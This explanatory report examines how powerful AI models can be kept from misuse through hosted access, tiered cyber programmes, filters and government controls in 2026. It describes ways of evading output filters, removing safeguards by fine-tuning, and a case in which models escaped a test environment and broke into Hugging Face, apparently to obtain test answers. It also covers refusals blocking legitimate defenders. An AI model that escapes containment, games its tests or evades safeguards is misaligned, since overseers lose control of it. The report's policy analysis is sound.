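# The deployment problem: keeping powerful AI models from being misused by people other than their developer

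## What the deployment problem is

The deployment problem is how to prevent powerful artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a disaster in the hands of people other than a careful developer, even when that developer's own model behaves as intended. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The model follows its users' instructions, and nearly all of them want help with ordinary programming or with securing their own systems. But one user wants to black out a region, and asks the model to map the grid operator's network, find the controllers behind the circuit breakers and write the commands that would open the breakers. If the model complies, it has not malfunctioned, because it is following this user's instructions as it follows everyone else's.

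Tests from 2026 give some idea of how near current models come to this case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks on practice networks called cyber ranges. One of these, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that power plants and factories use this kind of control technology. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the range and got stuck on its ordinary IT sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The testers had told the model to attack and given it a foothold in the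 network. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them for attack plans. Three of the ten succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, though nobody carried out the plans. Attackers are also using AI outside of tests. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes an August advisory in which US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to target Siemens controllers, which the energy, water and agricultural industries use to run pumps and monitor processes. The agencies said the attackers were doing reconnaissance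 and building tools.

### Why alignment does not settle it

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts in the way its developer intended. The paper distinguishes accidents, in which a system does something nobody wanted, from misuse, in which a user gets it to do something the developer did not want. Improving alignment is the obvious remedy for accidents, but its effect on misuse depends on whose intentions the system follows.

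A better-aligned AI system does more harm if the person giving it orders wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the *bad principal problem*, where the principal is the party with which the system is aligned. Better alignment makes the system more useful to a malicious principal. It also makes the system less likely to cause an accident that would hurt the principal, who then has less reason to hold back. Their examples include a totalitarian government that uses an AI system for mass surveillance.

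Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, extend the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They argue that intentional misuse of an AGI requires a fair degree of alignment, because nobody can carry out a deliberate plan with a system that does not reliably act on their goals. They first present a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, while an aligned one might let its operators seize it. They then soften the dilemma to a tradeoff, because some alignment methods could in principle not increase the risk of misuse, though they think many current methods plausibly do.

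The power-grid case seems to be an exception, because the attacker is only a user and the principal is the company. Guest and colleagues accept that there is no bad principal problem when the would-be misuser and the principal are different parties, and that closer alignment with the developer then makes the model more likely to refuse. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows why it matters whether a model is aligned with its developer or its user. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to whoever was using it, and only afterwards to avoid harmful answers. A tester who had access between the two stages posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons for each. That version was very well aligned by the standard of serving its user.

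But the principal can change, because anyone who holds a copy of a model's internal numbers can retrain it to follow their own instructions. In 2023, Guest and colleagues estimated that largely removing a language model's safety features cost hundreds of dollars on consumer-grade computers. If the grid attacker has a copy retrained this way, the attacker is the principal, and the developer's work on making the model capable and reliable helps the attack.

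### Two senses of the term

The phrase also has an older, wider meaning. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) asked how a company or government should act as it nears AI powerful enough to transform the world. He and a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, used "the AI deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful systems while unsure how safe they are and how close others are to deploying their own. A developer that moves too fast may release a system that causes a catastrophe by itself, but waiting may let someone less careful deploy first. In this sense, the chief worry is a system with dangerous aims of its own, and the proposed remedies range from safety research to worldwide monitoring of reckless projects.

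From here on, this report uses "deployment problem" in the narrower sense, which assumes that a careful developer already has a model that does what it should. The problem is how to stop other people from causing a catastrophe with that model, a copy of it, or a rival model of equal power.

The two questions overlap, because the conduct of the leading developers affects how many powerful models exist and how much care went into each. *alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if researchers solved alignment perfectly, developers rushing to be first might not apply the solution properly, and those who slowed down to do so would risk losing ground to less careful competitors.

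### Weights, copies and costs

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network performs well. The first stage of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

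Nearly all of that money is spent on finding the right numbers. These are then stored as files, which cost about as much to copy as any other large files. Anyone who has the files and enough computers to run them can use the model.

The weights of a *closed model* stay on the servers of the developer and its hosting partners, and outside users and programs send requests and receive answers through an *API* (application programming interface). When the developer uses this service to control who may do what with the model, the arrangement is called *structured access*. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*. Many people call such models open source, but most do not qualify because their developers withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also have a restrictive licence.

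Two techniques let people build on a finished model cheaply. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a small amount of data to change what the model does. A clinic might use it to improve a model's medical notes, and an attacker might use it to remove the model's refusals. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They also cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000, excluding the initial training, to fine-tune its V3 model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself produce a model more capable than the most advanced one, but it can help other developers quickly get close, even when the teacher is closed.

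### Four routes to other people

An ability that one developer has achieved can reach other people in four ways: the developer may let them use the model, the developer may publish the weights, someone may steal the weights, or another developer may build a model with the same ability.

| Route | What the first developer can see | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Requests, answers, account activity | Filters, refusals, usage limits, the model itself | One user's access or the whole service |
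| Published weights | Downloads and public variants, but no private use | Future releases only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |
| Theft | Possibly the break-in | Its own security, for the next attempt | Nothing that the thief holds |
| Rebuilding | Possibly the use of its API for distillation | The terms and limits of its own API | The rival's API access, but not the rival's model |

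Permitted use leaves the developer with the most control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its own model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. These powers are mostly useful for correcting mistakes. Guest and colleagues recommend release through an API for this reason, since a developer that has underestimated a model's dangers can still change how people use it, or whether they use it at all. The control is incomplete because users find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and because the developer can't take back an answer it has already sent. In the grid case, the company might notice the questions about circuit breakers and close the account, but it might notice them a week late.

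A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this for every downloaded copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names five properties that set downloadable models apart. More people have access to the model, they can customise it further, they can adapt and run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. Anyone with a copy can also merge the model with others, compress it for cheaper hardware, connect it to software tools so that it acts as an autonomous agent, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

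Publishing a model is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions. But a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't make anyone install a fix. If it finds a dangerous ability a month after publication, it can do little about the existing copies beyond warning people.

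Developers can have very little time to reconsider publishing a model's weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American government testing bodies on July 23, reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models did so in six or seven of ten attempts, after the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions keep on. Kimi K3 was clearly less capable at cyberattacks, but once its weights were published, Moonshot would no longer be able to add such safeguards to every copy.

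*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main parties that can still limit misuse after publication. They can check customers' identities and monitor use. Watermarks in the weights can help investigators recognise a modified copy. None of these measures affects someone who runs the model privately, so the developer has to take its own precautions before publication. One precaution is staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and monitors how people use the model at each step.

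Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the stolen model is usually stronger. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief has none of a company's reputational, legal or commercial reasons for caution. They knew of no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, and some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. Theft may at least leave the weights with fewer people than publication does, if the thief keeps them private.

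A rival company or a state can rebuild an ability without the first developer's weights by training its own model to the same level. The cost of doing so falls over time as chips and training methods improve. Distillation lowers it further, as does decentralised training, which spreads the work over several data centres and reduces the need for a single enormous one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. The first developer can observe a rival's work only through its own API. Anyone who distils a closed model has to collect its answers, and a developer that spots the pattern can close the accounts. It has no way to stop a rival that trains from scratch. Even a company that guards its weights perfectly and screens every customer can therefore only delay the spread of an ability.

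### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Each route adds to the number of people and organisations that could cause a disaster. A short calculation shows why the number matters even when each of them is very unlikely to do so. Let there be *n* actors, and let each have the same probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that one particular actor does not cause one is 1 − *p*. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

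1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each actor's yearly chance of causing a disaster, *p*, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1% with 10 actors, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. While the total risk is small, it is close to *p* times the number of actors, *n*, so ten times as many actors means about ten times the risk. The curve later flattens because no probability can exceed 100%. Additional years have the same effect as additional actors, so 10 actors over ten years carry the same 9.5% risk as 100 actors over one. To reduce the yearly risk with 1,000 actors to 1%, each would have to be about a hundred times safer.

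Each of these assumptions fails in practice. Actors are not equally dangerous, since a hospital and a sabotage unit may run the same model. When the probabilities differ, the chance of no disaster is found by multiplying together each actor's own chance of not causing one. For a given average probability, the risk of at least one disaster is then higher than if all actors were equally dangerous. In an extreme case, where 999 actors are harmless and one is certain to cause a disaster, the average is still 0.1%, but the risk is 100%. Keeping a model from a few of the worst actors can therefore do more good than keeping it from hundreds of ordinary ones.

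The assumption of independence also fails. If all the actors depend on the same hidden flaw, their disasters tend to happen together. With perfect correlation, the yearly chance of at least one disaster stays at 0.1% however many actors there are, but all the disasters happen in the same year. Actors also change one another's odds. People with powerful models can repair the software that the grid attacker meant to exploit, so *p* may fall as *n* rises, but competition between developers may raise it. An actor who could do the same damage with existing tools adds nothing to the total risk by gaining access to another model. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

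Guest and colleagues raise a similar concern about the number of actors, based on developers' incentives. A developer receives the profits from a deployment but bears only part of the risk, so over a range of safety levels, deploying a model benefits the developer but is bad for society. They call this range the *dangerous valley* and recommend limiting how many actors can unilaterally take everyone into it. They concede that such limits raise concerns about concentrated power. The formula omits that danger because it includes the number of actors but not how much each could do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone could be trusted with sole control of an aligned AGI, which is the case where *n* is 1.

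### Five positions

People who accept that the problem is real disagree about how to address it. Some want developers to keep the most capable models on their own servers, where they can monitor use and cut off anyone who misuses them. Others want governments to decide whether the most dangerous models can be released and who may use them. Supporters of open release want developers to publish weights under shared norms for testing and staged release, so that the models' benefits and power are not limited to a few companies. A fourth group expects powerful models to spread whatever anyone decides, and wants to make society harder to hurt and quicker to recover. A fifth argues that careful governments and developers must find and stop dangerous projects elsewhere, because one reckless project outside the rules could undo everyone else's precautions.

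## The case for keeping models on the developer's servers

Supporters of structured access want people to be able to use a powerful model without being able to copy or alter it. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that a model's weights are both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use when the weights run on the right computers. A developer can therefore keep the weights private while letting people use the model in certain ways.

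Shevlane distinguishes *use controls*, which govern who may use the model and for what, from *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop users from changing the model or building their own version. A developer needs both, because vetting customers achieves little if any one of them can copy the model, retrain it and give it to people who would have failed the vetting.

Shevlane thinks publishing a model with its dangerous part missing works less well, because practical knowledge has no "sweet spot" that allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by publishing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive answers, and everyone else had nothing usable.

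A hosted service also lets the developer correct a wrong guess about how people will use a model. Use is hard to predict, partly because a technology's effects depend on other technologies that appear later. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filter covered a very broad range of biology questions, and Anthropic then worked on making it more precise. The alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, was to hold the model back until the safeguards were much better. A developer that can change limits after release therefore also has a reason to release sooner.

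Keeping the weights also lets a developer withdraw a model. That June, the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Because Anthropic had kept the weights, its customers had no copies to keep running.

### API access on the scale of release options

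Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the options on a scale with six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the model in steps and studies the effects between them.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a simple interface, such as a chat page.
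4. API: outside programs can also send requests, and the developer may allow extras such as fine-tuning.
5. Downloadable: users get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is public, including the data and code.

API access is the most open level at which users never hold the weights. Solaiman considers it well suited to structured access because outsiders can do research on the model while the developer tracks what they do. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer can serve either the public or only approved users. Restricting downloads to approved users is unreliable, since they can pass the files on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them within 12 days.

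OpenAI tried two of these options in quick succession. In 2019 it released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners studied the risks. OpenAI thought the smaller versions would write less convincing fake news. These versions were also worse at everything else, and anyone could modify them, so Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access.

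In 2020, OpenAI gave approved users access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a text, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive cases individually, including tools for writing social media posts. Companies that built applications on GPT-3 also needed approval. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been approved, while an open-ended one would not. Shevlane notes that OpenAI also had commercial motives for this arrangement. Among the language models that Solaiman tracked from 2018 to 2022, restricted access became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies.

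### One request, step by step

If the grid attacker is a customer of a hosted model and asks it to map the operator's network and write commands to open the breakers, the developer can intervene at several points, starting with the account.

Anthropic has a programme that places fewer restrictions on security professionals. Individual applicants need an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. These checks deter people who want to hide their identity from the company, and make it harder for someone who has lost an account to return under a new name. They can't detect a malicious employee of a genuine security firm, or a thief who has that employee's login. Anthropic therefore also requires multi-factor login, which must be phishing-resistant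 from December 15, 2026. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for a similar programme, that its extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

An account's access tier determines how the service responds to a request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request for working code to exploit a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. For an approved defender, the same model wrote the code and a dummy server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, also ran the code against a live website. Tiers keep most strangers from getting the strongest help, but the developer can't easily confirm that a customer has permission to attack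 a particular system, so an approved tester could use the same tools against someone else's power grid.

The next safeguard is an input filter, usually a *classifier*, a program trained to sort text into categories. On Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the building of advanced AI. The service can then refuse the request or pass it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as *Behold Mythos!* explains. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The filter would probably catch the attacker's request as worded above, but it is less useful against a request that is harmful only because of who sends it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about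 to fix the code or from someone planning to break into it.

If the request passes the filter, the model itself may still refuse, because the developer has trained it to. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, and with 2.0% when OpenAI removed the surrounding filters for approved defenders, so the model's training alone blocked nearly all of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0%. A model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse, but it cannot check whether a user's story is true, and a jailbreak may defeat its training.

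An output filter examines the answer before the user receives it. An attacker can try to get past it by having the model write in code or replace dangerous words with innocent-looking ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that counter this by judging an answer together with the conversation that produced it. To save computing power, the system runs its heavier checks only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged. Even so, the attacker could ask for a network scanner in one conversation and a guide to a brand of controller in another, and each answer would look harmless.

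Developers that keep a model on their own servers can use logs to connect requests that are part of the same attack. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over several requests, as SecurityBrief Asia reported. Some customers are exempt, and the company stores none of their traffic. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that a developer may see less about who is using a model and why when customers reach it through another company's cloud platform.

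People then review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic requires this human review by default in its programme for security professionals, and restricted the programme on Amazon's Bedrock platform in October because Bedrock did not yet support the review. If an attacker has spread the work over three accounts, reviewers might link them through a shared payment card or target. They can't do so if two of the accounts are with another company, unless the companies share information.

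Finally, the developer can suspend the attacker's account. If the attacker only wanted code and already has it, this comes too late. Suspension is more effective against an attack that an AI agent is carrying out, because the agent needs access to the model for every step.

### Restricted release in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and maintainers of open-source software could apply. Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses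 in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and would later charge $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received. The programmer Simon Willison, who is not involved in the project, wrote in the title of a 2026 post on Project Glasswing that the restriction sounded necessary.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company also said that general release would need safeguards that neither it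 nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. About a week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with the filters described above, and kept Mythos 5 for existing partners.

OpenAI began by verifying individuals. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, and announced in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company said it wanted "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks that it could increasingly automate, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It still reserved its most permissive models for a smaller group of vetted organisations and researchers.

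The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. OpenAI reorganised its programme in August under the name Daybreak. Anthropic introduced three tiers on October 6, and Glasswing members moved to the highest.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity check, description of the work, multi-factor login |
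| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks to test security, writing exploits | Evidence of security work, staff background checks, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Review together with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Review of identity and intended use |
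| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security tests, vulnerability research | Further approval for the newest specialised model |

Under both programmes, customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass on their access. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee admission. For Daybreak Blue users, it relaxes its standard safeguards on several older models but keeps them on its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

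### Defenders whom the safeguards block

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Over a weekend, it collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no credentials or attacker data left the company.

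Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own report, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

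Delangue also argued that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, who ignore guardrails. But five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills with refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. The break-in was therefore an accident at a developer with closed weights, and it involved no malicious customer or downloaded model. Structured access controls what outsiders do with a model, so it does not protect against accidents in the developer's own tests.

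The blocked requests are still a real drawback, and not only for Hugging Face. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The companies address this through the tiers, which now permit incident response even at the lower levels. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in.

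Tiered access works best for defenders who apply early. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is a long wait during a break-in, and it warns that some approved work will still trigger a filter. Tiers also do not give defenders the privacy that Hugging Face had with GLM 5.2, because Anthropic's programme normally requires data retention. The company plans to let eligible organisations keep that data in cloud storage they control.

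The number of defenders is another difficulty. In June, when about 200 organisations had been offered Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Faster identity checks let more of them in, but each approval gives a less restricted model to another group of employees and to anyone who steals their logins.

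### Rivals without the same limits

If one developer restricts access to its model, others can still release similar ones. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Forlini cites a report that GLM 5.2 already matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

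Sacks's argument is strong for tasks that an open-weight model already does well. If a hosted service refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can download an open model instead, so the refusal prevents little harm and still hinders honest users. The argument is much weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do, because the attacker has no equivalent model to use. A developer that accepts both points would relax its limits on an ability as open models catch up, but keep limits on its newest models. OpenAI's stricter rules for GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with that approach.

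For those newest abilities, supporters of restricted release can reply that a delay is worth having. Project Glasswing gave the owners of important software time to find and fix its flaws before attackers had a similar model. The benefit depends on how much they fix in that time. By June, Anthropic thought finding flaws was no longer the main constraint, because checking reports, notifying the people responsible and installing fixes took longer.

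### Who decides whom to trust

Structured access lets private companies choose who can use some of the best available tools. Organisations spent the two months after the Mythos announcement lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic now considers an applicant's line of work, the laws it operates under, and whether someone could force it to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A security firm that loses access may have to compete with firms that still have it.

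Shevlane doubts that publishing weights would spread this power. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but has no say in how others use it. Wide availability may also help those who are already powerful. Making handcuffs easy to get helps the police make arrests, but it doesn't give ordinary people the power to arrest anyone. An employee likewise can't turn AI surveillance software on the boss. A developer that controls access could even refuse it to governments that want to use AI for political repression.

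Keeping models on the developers' servers does not make the companies accountable, and Shevlane accepts that power over the models will be shared only if structured access is part of a wider system of governance. Governments or independent bodies could set standards for which abilities developers offer and to whom, and require developers to let outside researchers examine their models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further, proposing that regulators or an independent standards body define the tiers of access. Anthropic has suggested that, in the medium term, projects like Glasswing might ideally be run by an independent body.

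For now, the US government takes part only in the most sensitive decisions, such as Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access. A European electricity company that wants to use Claude to run this kind of attack test on its own grid needs approval from an American company, which reviews the application with the US government.

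## The case for government approval of models and users

A company's decision about who may use its model also affects people who have no dealings with the company. If a hosted model helps the grid attacker black out a region, most of the people who lose heat and water will not be the company's customers. Supporters of government approval conclude that a public authority should have a say in which dangerous models are released and who may use them.

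The economic argument for government approval is that a developer does not bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn a company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, so the release benefits society only if users gain more than $2 billion beyond what they pay. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million and the release is still profitable. The threat of lawsuits would not deter the release, because the company could not pay for most of the damage. This is an example of what Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley.

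Competition weakens voluntary restraint further. A developer that holds a model back gives up revenue, and the harm may happen anyway if a rival releases a similar model a few months later. Private limits on an ability are then only as effective as those of the least careful company that has it. A careful company may prefer a binding rule that costs it money, provided the rule also binds its rivals. A state can impose such a rule within its territory. It can also demand documents, fine or prosecute a company that refuses, and use secret intelligence about likely attackers.

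Some of the companies and lawyers who work on the problem accept much of this argument. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though it objected in the same post to having its own models blocked. After several AI agents had escaped their developers' control, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory reports of such incidents and a power to investigate the serious ones.

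### Five kinds of control

"Government approval" covers several instruments, which differ in what sets them off and whom they bind.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | A model of a certain size or ability, or a serious incident | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| Pre-release testing | A plan to release a capable model | The developer | The release goes ahead when the test period ends |
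| Licence to release | A plan to release a capable model | The developer | The model stays unreleased |
| Restriction on a class of user | A request for access from someone in that class | The developer and the excluded users | Those users stay excluded |
| Emergency shutdown | Evidence of danger after release | The developer and all its users | The model stays in service |

In the grid case, a disclosure duty would require the developer to tell officials that the model can write commands for circuit breakers. Testing would let officials check how well it does so, but they would need a further power, such as a licence requirement, to stop its release. A restriction on users might exclude customers from a hostile state, but not a domestic saboteur. Emergency shutdown, the power for which the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named, would cut the attacker off mid-attack if the model were running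 on the developer's servers.

The last column of the table matters because agencies are often slow. A slow agency loses its chance to object under a testing scheme, but under a licensing scheme it delays a product that may be harmless, and defenders have to wait along with everyone else.

### The order of June 2

At the start of 2026, US federal law imposed none of these controls on AI models in general. A California law, SB 53, had just begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on them and tell the state about serious safety incidents. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that in May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then shelved the order after a few last-minute calls. That draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority. According to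 BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners, while some in the industry wanted a limit of 14 days. On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under section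 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' repost of a Bloomberg report.

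Export controls normally work through published rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence. The Commerce Department can instead tell one company privately, in an *"is informed" letter*, that particular exports now need a licence. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received them as recently as 2025. The June letter to Anthropic was new in its breadth, since it covered every foreign person instead of named customers.

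It also covered *deemed exports*. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country, so Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office use Fable 5.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Checking individual logins would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies had built the models into coding tools and sales systems, so a foreign employee might use Fable 5 without knowing it. The licence requirement applied to only one class of users, but the emergency shutdown also cut off American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems.

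### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what had raised that risk.

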